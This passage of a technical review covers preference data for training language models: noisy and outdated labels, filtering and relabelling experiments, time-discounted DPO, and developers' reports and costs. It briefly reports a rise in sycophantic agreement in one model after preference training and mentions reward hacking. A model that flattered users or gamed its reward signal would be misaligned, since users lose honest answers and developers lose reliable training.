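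Their own explanations are of this kind. GPT-4 often gave the same score to both responses in an UltraFeedback pair, so the choice between them is arbitrary. HelpSteer's pairs also look like near-ties, since the differences between the new scores cluster around zero. UltraFeedback's labels agree with human judgements only 59 to 68 percent of the time, and the reward model Cui and colleagues trained on them was right in 66 to 71 percent of cases. The stored labels were therefore noisy from the beginning, though FsfairX also makes mistakes.

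FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback, which probably raises its agreement with that dataset. It also came out about six months before TuluDPO, so when it disagrees with the newer labels in TuluDPO, it is an older judge, not a later one, that would have chosen differently.

The code dataset fits the view that many disagreements reflect close calls, because a bug is a clearer reason to reject a response than a slightly worse explanation. Djuhera and colleagues also scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a Skywork reward model, and the score differences between chosen and rejected responses had a similar overall distribution. However, two reward models can produce similar distributions even if they disagree with the original labels on different pairs.

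One could separate ageing from noise by having the original judge relabel a sample of pairs. If GPT-4's 2023 version changed its label on 20 percent of them and a current judge disagreed with the original labels on 25 percent, only the extra five points would need an explanation other than noise. The direction of the disagreements would also help, because noise should be roughly balanced, while a change of standard should favour particular kinds of response, such as shorter answers or ones that don't refuse.

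### What happens when the disputed pairs go

Djuhera and colleagues removed the pairs that FsfairX ranked in the opposite order and trained again. They used versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with the same instruction tuning, and kept each model's training settings fixed. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction-following. Before DPO, Llama scored 50.09 and Qwen 56.55.

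| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, disputed pairs removed | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, disputed pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

All ten scores rose, by 0.9 points on average. This gain is small in absolute terms but large compared with the gain from DPO itself. DPO on all of UltraFeedback's pairs raised Llama's average by 1.3 points, while DPO without the disputed pairs raised it by nearly 2.8.

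The gains are uneven across tests. More than half of Llama's improvement on UltraFeedback comes from two of the 14 benchmarks, TruthfulQA and the programming test HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its rise of 6.7 points means about 11 more problems solved. Still, ten increases out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance.

The reason removal helps is less clear. Dropping a fifth or more of the data might be harmless or even useful by itself, and Djuhera and colleagues did not test this by removing the same number of pairs at random. They did compare two filters on a newer dataset, *HelpSteer3*. Keeping only the pairs that FsfairX ranked the same way as the stored label raised the average by 0.72 points for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen. Keeping only the 40 percent or so with the largest score gaps lowered it by 1.08 points for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. Discarding data therefore does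 not always help, although the second filter probably discarded much more of it.

Removing disputed pairs also changes the responses the model learns from. FsfairX scores the chosen response in these pairs below the rejected one, so removing them tends to raise the average quality of the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters more than anything else about a pair. The improvement could therefore come from better chosen responses, whether or not removal also reduces the number of wrong labels.

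To test whether the old labels are outdated, one could reverse the disputed labels and keep the pairs. Reversing should do better than removing if FsfairX ranks most of these pairs correctly, and worse if most are near-ties or FsfairX errors. Djuhera and colleagues only removed pairs, so their results support cleaning old data but don't show whether new labels would improve it.

#### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues then built their own dataset, *UltraMix*, from all five sources. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rated each prompt for clarity, specificity and difficulty. The first version kept a pair if its prompt was good and more than trivially difficult, its label matched FsfairX's ranking, and its chosen response scored reasonably well for its dataset. After duplicates were removed, 170,000 pairs remained, and models trained on them were weak at following instructions and writing code. The team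 added back 17,000 pairs, mainly mathematics and code, and then 3,000 pairs on information-seeking and reasoning.

The final 190,000 pairs are 30 percent fewer than TuluDPO's, and 81 percent of them come from TuluDPO. UltraMix beat every original dataset on average for all eight models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters. They also trained with parts of the recipe missing:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
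|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO as released | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| All five sources, disputed pairs removed | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| All five sources, weak prompts removed | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix recipe without the label check | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Checking labels added about three points within the full recipe, but the pooled data still scored below unfiltered TuluDPO after the label check. This seems odd given the ten improvements above. One likely reason is that pooling adds a large number of code pairs, which mostly pass the label check but train Llama poorly on most other tasks. The table has no row for the unfiltered pooled data, so it cannot show how much the label check contributes alone. It does show that a dataset with cleaner labels can still be worse than one with a better mix of tasks.

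### Changing the labels, or changing everything but the prompts

UltraFeedback includes both GPT-4's aspect scores and its overall grades, so the two kinds of label can be compared. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with DPO on each set of ratings. The model averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks before preference training, 60.3 with the overall grades and 61.0 with the averaged aspect scores. The judge and the pool of responses were the same, so the 0.7-point difference comes from how the judge graded and which pairs those grades produced.

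They also divided UltraFeedback into subsets and concluded that aspect-by-aspect grading matters more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' emphasis on the quality of the chosen response, because the judge's grades determine which response counts as chosen, and a better judge selects better examples from the same pool.

In a comparison of 14 datasets, Ivison and colleagues found a more striking sign that models take on the judge's standards. Training on users' votes from Chatbot Arena lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and to 58.1 with the 2024 data. They suggest that the voters tended to prefer more toxic answers. The prompts and responses also differ from those in the other datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, the drops are a reason for caution even when preference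 data is recent and comes from people.

#### UltraFeedback with responses from newer models

A developer who distrusts both the responses and the labels can keep only the prompts and replace the rest. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated new responses with 30 open-weight models from 12 families, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. A large language model graded the responses on the same four aspects that GPT-4 had used in 2023. The researchers then used DPO to train the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B model on pairs selected by various methods.

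The first column of numbers gives the gain over the starting model, in percentage points, averaged over GSM8K, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval 2 and the instruction-following test IFEval. The second gives the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, for a reward model trained on the same pairs. The researchers estimate that differences below 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second could be due to chance.

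| Responses and pair selection | Gain from DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| New responses, UltraFeedback's own rule | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| New responses, two at random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| New responses, best and worst of 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| New responses, DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| New responses, DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 13.7 | 10.0 |

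The first two rows matter most here. When the researchers kept UltraFeedback's rule of pairing the best of four responses with a random one of the other three, using newer models' responses and a new judge's labels gave no overall improvement over the original data. This suggests that the 2023 labels were not badly out of date for these tasks, since replacing them should then have helped.

The average hides differences between benchmarks. With the new data, AlpacaEval 2 improved by 7.2 points instead of 3.0, but IFEval gained nothing instead of 2.5. Melikidze and colleagues changed the responses and the labels together, so a better judge could have made up for a weaker pool of responses, or a better pool for a weaker judge. The new pool includes responses from some very small models, while the old one included responses from GPT-4. Four benchmarks of this sort would also hardly detect a change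 in standards such as when a model should refuse.

Choosing different pairs did help. DRTS and DeltaUCB both use an ensemble of small reward networks, which the researchers update after each batch of labels. The ensemble estimates a score for each of the 30 responses and an uncertainty for each score. DeltaUCB selects the two responses whose scores could plausibly lie furthest apart. DRTS draws a random score for each response from within its uncertainty and selects the responses with the highest and lowest draws. The judge then compares only two responses per prompt. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 pairs selected at random or by UltraFeedback's rule.

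Two older selection methods gained only 1.6 and 2.3 points. They search for the best responses, so they often pair two strong ones. Their small gains are hard to reconcile with the experiments of Pan and colleagues, in which the gap between the two responses mattered little. Perhaps two strong answers from a pool like this are often too similar for DPO to learn much from them.

The last row uses no judge. The larger Qwen model's response always counts as better, so comparing these labels with a judge's is not informative. This method gave the best DPO result, though much of the gain comes from AlpacaEval 2. A reward model trained on the same pairs was poor, and the pairs did much less well with IPO and another loss, SimPO.

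### When the preference itself changes

In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) simulated preferences that change over time, which none of the work above tests. They gave every pair a date between 1 and 100, labelled the early pairs by one standard and the late pairs by another, and tested the model on the late standard. Because they assigned the dates at random, old and new pairs contain the same sort of response, and only the labels go out of date. In the gold-model experiments, the responses go out of date instead.

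They simulated the change in three ways:

- On 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the judge switched from PairRM to ArmoRM at step 51, 66 or 81. They also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagree, from 50 to 100 percent.
- On survey questions about global issues, the labels followed American opinion for the first third of the period, moved gradually, and followed opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last third.
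- On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, the labels switched from ArmoRM's helpfulness score to its safety score, suddenly or by degrees. The two conflict on questions such as how best to rob a store.

Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by a factor that shrinks with age:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma(h_i).$$

Here $h_i$ is the difference that ordinary DPO puts inside $\sigma$, $t_i$ is the pair's date and $T$ is the present, step 101. With $\gamma = 1$ the method is ordinary DPO. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value used on UltraFeedback, a pair from step 100 gets full weight, one from step 50 gets 8 percent and one from step 1 gets 0.6 percent.

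Adding up these factors shows what discounting does to the balance between the two judges:

| Judge changes at step | Share of pairs with new labels | Share of total weight on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

In the last row, ordinary DPO trains on four old labels for every new one. When the two judges disagree on every pair, it learns the old preference, like the policy trained on mixed labels in the earlier example. Discounting the old labels gives the new judge's labels most of the weight.

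The results with Llama 2 7B follow this arithmetic. Son and colleagues measured how often the trained policy ranked test pairs as the new standard would. When the change was strong and recent, ordinary DPO trailed the discounted version by as much as 20 percent, and the discounted version always stayed above 50 percent accuracy. When national opinion shifted gradually, DPO reached about 55 percent and the discounted version over 60. When the standard moved gradually from helpfulness to safety, the discounted version led by more than 10 percent. Adding the date to the prompt so that the model could learn the change made no real difference to DPO on the opinion data.

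When the judge never changed, discounting did not worsen the results. This is a little surprising, because by the effective-sample-size formula given earlier, 10,000 pairs discounted at $\gamma = 0.95$ are equivalent to only about 3,900 equally weighted ones, which was evidently enough for this measure. In theory, drift slows learning. For a simplified class of policies, Son and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, while comparable bounds without drift shrink as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many pairs instead of four. Their best choice of $\gamma$ also requires knowing an upper limit on the total change in preferences.

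Ignoring drift hurts performance only when the drift is severe. On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO did as well as the discounted version when the two judges disagreed on 70 percent of pairs or fewer. Djuhera and colleagues found disagreement on 20 to 30 percent of pairs in real datasets, and much of that is probably noise. On the harmlessness prompts, however, discounting already helped at 70 percent disagreement.

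Tang and colleagues found that ranking accuracy is also a weak guide to what a policy writes. The 20 percent loss is in recognising the new preference, and the loss in the model's answers could be larger or smaller.

Discounting by date has practical problems too. It requires dates, and merged collections like TuluDPO come without detailed information about each pair. It also assumes that age makes a label wrong, so a correct 2023 solution to an equation gets the same small weight as a 2023 opinion about how chatty an answer should be. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) uses a similar-looking method, but it doesn't address this problem because it weights pairs by their position within a conversation, not by the age of their labels.

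### Changed minds and unsteady ones

Giving more weight to recent labels makes sense if people have changed their minds for good reasons. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) investigated how stable human comparisons are. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, making 60 comparisons in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of these comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that participants would not recognise them.

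The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were more consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient than when the facts were mixed. A good part of the 20 to 30 percent disagreement in public datasets could therefore come from labellers' inconsistency with themselves, though choosing between patients is a very different task from choosing between chatbot answers.

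Random slips did not explain all of the change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. They also used a method adapted from DPO to train a small network on one session, then tested it on later ones. For the 153 least steady participants, its errors increased with time in three of four tests, so their stored answers had started to become less useful within a fortnight.

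But the later answers were not clearly better. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later answers deserve more weight. Or they may have got tired and cut corners, in which case the earlier answers are the ones to keep. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues argue that one would have to ask people for their reasons to tell which happened. They suggest reweighting, as Son and colleagues do, for real changes of view, and noise-resistant training for random changes, where discounting would throw away good labels.

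### After a developer rewrites the rules

A written standard is easier to handle in this respect because the developer knows when and why it changed. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) reports a common view in work on changing preferences that alignment should follow gradual changes in norms instead of a fixed snapshot. To apply that view to a stored dataset, the developer has to decide which old pairs a new rule affects.

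In none of these experiments did researchers relabel a dataset after a developer rewrote its policy. Son and colleagues came closest when they simulated a switch from helpfulness to safety, and ordinary DPO fell further behind the later the switch came. Ivison and colleagues did change the grading instructions, but both versions describe roughly the same idea of a good answer.

Suppose a company has 100,000 preference pairs, 2,000 of which concern medication doses. It used to instruct labellers to prefer refusals to dose questions, but now wants them to prefer careful answers. Even if this change reversed all 2,000 labels, the old and new labels would still agree on 98 percent of the dataset, so an audit of overall agreement would miss the problem. A model trained on the old labels would still learn to refuse dose questions.

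Relabelling the 2,000 outdated pairs would be fairly cheap and more precise than discounting every old pair, since the other 98,000 are still right. It works where one of the two stored responses fits the new guidelines. Where both are refusals, relabelling can only mark the more polite one as better, so the company also needs new responses.

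## What developers report doing, and what it costs

Technical reports from companies and institutes describe how developers build preference data for finished models. They are weaker evidence about stored and fresh data than the experiments above, because a new release usually changes the base model, prompts, judge and training settings together, and few reports vary only the source of the responses. But the reports give costs, which most experiments leave out.

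### New human comparisons every week

Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early large-scale effort to refresh human labels. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw responses from two versions of the model, and chose one. Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest model before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the policy changes. The later experiments with frozen reward models confirmed this drop in accuracy. By the end, Meta had about 1.4 million comparisons of its own.

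Meta started with public preference datasets and later kept them in the data mixture because they did no visible harm and might make reward hacking harder.

At this stage, Meta sampled several answers per prompt and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest reward. Training the third version only on the second version's answers made it worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta says it fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds, but it gives no figures. This fits the earlier finding that imitation depends more on how good an answer is than on how recent it is.

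The report also shows how noisy new labels can be. On held-out comparisons from Meta's annotators, the helpfulness reward model matched the human choice only 63.2 percent of the time. The match rate was 80.7 percent where annotators had rated one response significantly better and 54.7 percent where they saw almost no difference. This is another reason not to treat disagreement with an old label as a sign that the label is out of date.

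### A few of the model's own responses in a large stored mixture

The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a mostly stored dataset. The team used UltraFeedback's method but replaced many of the models in the pool with newer ones and had GPT-4o grade the responses. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 pairs. In 19,444 of these, about 7 percent, one response came from the instruction-tuned model about to be trained and the other from an outside model.

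The team tested this choice on one set of prompts, comparing pairs written entirely by outside models, pairs that always included one of the model's own responses, and a mixture of the two. Including the model's own responses raised average performance. Pan and colleagues later found that a 10 percent share gave most of the benefit. The model wrote these responses only once, before training.

In another test, which came close to a pure relabelling experiment, five AI judges labelled the same UltraFeedback responses to 10,000 prompts, and the team trained a model on each set of labels. The models' average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o, so swapping one competent judge for another made little difference to them. But all five judges date from 2024, so the test doesn't show what happens when judging standards change over several years.

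Replacing both responses and labels did help. The team took the prompts from UltraFeedback and two other datasets, generated new responses and labels with its own pipeline, and got better models than it did by training on the original datasets. The final mixture's advantage over UltraFeedback was also larger at 70 billion parameters (3.3 points) than at 8 billion (1.8 points). The team suspects this is because UltraFeedback's responses come mostly from models weaker than the 70B model was before preference training.

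### When newer responses and a newer judge did not help

A year later the Allen Institute tried the same kind of update again and got a different result. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and updated the pool of response-writing models. The table gives scores for a 7-billion-parameter development model trained on each version of the data, and the average covers nine benchmarks.

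| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 | 83.2 |
| Stored pairs made for OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 35.2 | 84.5 |
| Newer judge and newer responses | 55.4 | 47.5 | 80.8 |
| The same, with weak models added to the pool | 56.3 | 44.4 | 81.9 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst response | 57.4 | 47.0 | 82.3 |
| Large model's response over a small model's, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 | 78.6 |
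| Judged pairs and large-over-small pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 | 83.0 |

The update gained 12 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost nearly 4 on IFEval, leaving the average unchanged. Melikidze and colleagues saw the same pattern when they rebuilt UltraFeedback with newer models. The Olmo team attributes this to almost all the new models being good, which made the chosen and rejected responses too alike. Adding worse responses improved the results.

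About two thirds of the last row's lead over the row above comes from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so the improvement is less general than it looks.

### Learning from the difference between two weak models

The argument for large-over-small pairs comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write a better response than either. To test this, they removed every response from UltraFeedback that came from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 before training on the remaining data, 56.1 after imitating the chosen responses, and 64.5 after DPO on the pairs.

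Pan and colleagues' formula for pairs from two fixed sources shows how this can work. Suppose a larger outside model solves a problem 60 percent of the time, a smaller one 40 percent, and the policy 80 percent. With $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the policy's probability of a correct answer by $0.6/0.4$ and of a wrong one by $0.4/0.6$. After rescaling so that the two probabilities add up to one, the policy is right 90 percent of the time. Training it to imitate the larger model would instead have lowered its accuracy towards 60 percent.

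The formula also implies that DPO can overshoot, especially at a small $\beta$. Geng and colleagues started with a model that used 5.9 bold headings per answer and trained it on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two. The trained model used 81 headings per answer, making nearly every word a heading. When they reversed the pairs, so that two headings were preferred to three, the trained model used 1.1 per answer.

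In their full-scale test, Geng and colleagues used the Tülu 3 prompts and the same instruction-tuned 8B model. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, with no judge to compare them. The resulting model matched the released Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks. The chosen responses still had to be roughly as good as those of the model being trained, but above that level, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most. Pan and colleagues had instead found that the quality of the chosen response matters far more than the gap. Some of the disagreement may come from what they measured, since Pan and colleagues used chat win rates and Geng and colleagues used a broad average.

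The Olmo team used this method for its reasoning model, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. Training a 7B model further to imitate the 32B model's responses lowered its average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. In a separate comparison based on single runs, the model started at an average of 70.1. Reinforcement learning on its own fresh responses raised this to 71.9, DPO on the stored pairs to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Training on stored pairs can therefore be a good starting point for training on fresh responses.

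This success doesn't always carry over to other models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests on Qwen2 1.5B, which averaged 40.2 before training. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised that average by only 0.2 points, perhaps because one pair of models differs in too few useful ways. A mixed preference set made for OLMo 2 raised it by 3.2.

Labelling by model size also means nobody has checked what the policy is learning to prefer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports one consequence in Olmo 3 7B, whose rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user to please them) more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on pairs that favour the larger model's response produced more sycophantic agreement than training only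 on GPT-judged pairs. No judge assigns the size-based labels, so they can't become outdated relative to one, but they can still conflict with what the developer wants.

The Olmo team noticed one such conflict. Both the GPT judge and the size rule favoured longer responses, but the team wanted its chat model to be concise. Without relabelling anything, it kept only the chat pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores at first, but the model was better after reinforcement learning.

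### A critic that trains alongside the policy

The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further towards keeping the judge current when it trained Kimi K2, a large open-weight model released in 2025. It first trained the judge, called the critic, on a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote several answers to each open-ended prompt, and the critic compared them in pairs against written rubrics. Meanwhile, Moonshot kept training the critic on the policy's latest answers to problems with checkable results.

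This gives the critic new evidence from outside the model, which a purely self-rewarding system lacks. But the evidence concerns problems such as mathematics, and the method assumes that getting better at judging those also makes the critic better at judging essays. The rubrics are easier to keep up to date, because a change in their wording affects every later comparison. Moonshot still kept some stored data, mixing hand-picked examples into the training so that the model would not forget them, much as Meta had brought back its old samples.

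### Research agents trained on stored searches

Fresh responses are much more expensive when the model has to search the web for several minutes to write each one. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent without any online reinforcement learning. They first taught it to imitate 33,000 successful searches by stronger models. The agent then attempted each question in a set several times, and an AI judge scored the attempts. The researchers paired the two best attempts at each question with the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per question and about 21,000 in all, and ran ordinary DPO on these pairs.

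The attempts came from the agent as it was when DPO began, as in the offline runs of Lanchantin and colleagues. DPO improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The table shows results on three of these benchmarks, with other agents for comparison.

| Agent | Last stage of training | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B | Imitation | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 |
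| OffSeeker 8B | DPO on stored attempts | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 |
| WebExplorer 8B | Online reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 |
| DeepDive 9B | Imitation | – | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| DeepDive 9B | Online reinforcement learning | – | 15.1 | 6.3 |
| WebSailor-v2 30B | Imitation | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| WebSailor-v2 30B | Online reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a strong research agent doesn't need online reinforcement learning. OffSeeker's scores support that for an agent of its size, but they don't show that online training adds nothing. Online training raised WebSailor-v2's BrowseComp-ZH score by almost 16 points, though it hardly changed DeepDive's. These agents differ in size, data and starting point. The main results don't include OffSeeker after a full online run, which would settle whether online training adds anything.

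They ran 50 steps of online training to measure how long it takes and what it costs. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, so the run took 17 to 25 hours, and the searches cost about $350. They estimate from other developers' published settings that searches cost more than $2,918 for WebExplorer and $4,300 for DeepDive.

Zhou and colleagues put OffSeeker's own search cost at zero, but this excludes the searches that produced the stored attempts. Four attempts yield at most four pairs, so 21,000 pairs need at least 21,000 attempts. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of about 11 tool calls per attempt for a larger model and priced searches at $1 per thousand. At those rates, 21,000 attempts cost roughly $235 if every call is a search. The saving comes from paying this once and reusing the attempts in every later run.

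### The price of generating, labelling and training

Generation takes up most of the computing in online training. *Olmo 3* reports that training took only 125 seconds of a representative 1,000-second reinforcement learning step. The 32B reasoning model used about five times as much computing for generation as for training, and the 7B model about 14 times as much. Responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Letting the generators take new weights in the middle of a response made the system up to four times faster. Part of a response may then come from slightly older weights, but the frequency experiments described earlier suggest that this does little harm.

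The next table converts published training times into costs at $2 per GPU-hour, the price the Olmo team uses.

| Training run | Responses | Time and hardware | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | Stored | 10 hours on 8 GPUs | $160 |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | Stored | 19 hours on 64 GPUs | $2,400 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, reinforcement learning | Fresh | 5 days on 224 GPUs | $54,000 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, continuation of that run | Fresh | 21 days on 224 GPUs | $226,000 |

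These runs are not directly comparable, because the Olmo responses are far longer and the DPO rows leave out the writing and labelling of the pairs. *Tulu 3* offers a fairer comparison, since it also reports training with PPO on the prompts of a DPO mixture. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many machine-hours, and its scores were slightly lower. The team had not tuned PPO's reward model; doing so could have improved the results but would have taken more compute. Iterative DPO falls between the two, taking about three times as long as one pass over stored pairs in experiments by Zhang, Zhou and Cai.

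Labelling with an AI judge is cheap by comparison. Geng and colleagues put the GPT-4o bill for Tülu 3 at about $10,000, or less than 4 cents for each of 271,000 prompts. Their recipe avoids that bill and generates the responses with about 6 percent of the original computing. At GPT-4o's rate, relabelling the 2,000 medication pairs in the earlier example would cost under $100. The whole Olmo 3 Think 32B project cost an estimated $2.75 million, so the price of an AI judge should not stop a developer of that size from replacing labels it no longer trusts. The same reasoning does not apply to a university group that wants to train a web-searching agent.

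Stored data also saves more with every experiment. The Olmo team tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO, because some skills got worse with too many pairs while others were still improving. All these runs could use the same responses. Online training has to generate new responses for each run, so the runs differ in their data as well as their settings, which makes it harder to tell why one did better. Stored pairs also let developers compute the reference model's probabilities once and save them, as the Tülu team did to free memory. People can inspect and filter the pairs before training, and other groups can download them and repeat the work.

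Some stored data can't be replaced. When the Tülu team updated UltraFeedback's pool in 2024, some of the 2023 models were already inaccessible, so their responses survive only in datasets. Human comparisons are even harder to recreate. Meta's conversations averaged 3.9 turns, and each depended on what one annotator asked a particular version of the model. Collecting 1.4 million new comparisons would cost $1.4 million even at an assumed dollar each, and they would record different people's opinions of a different model's answers.
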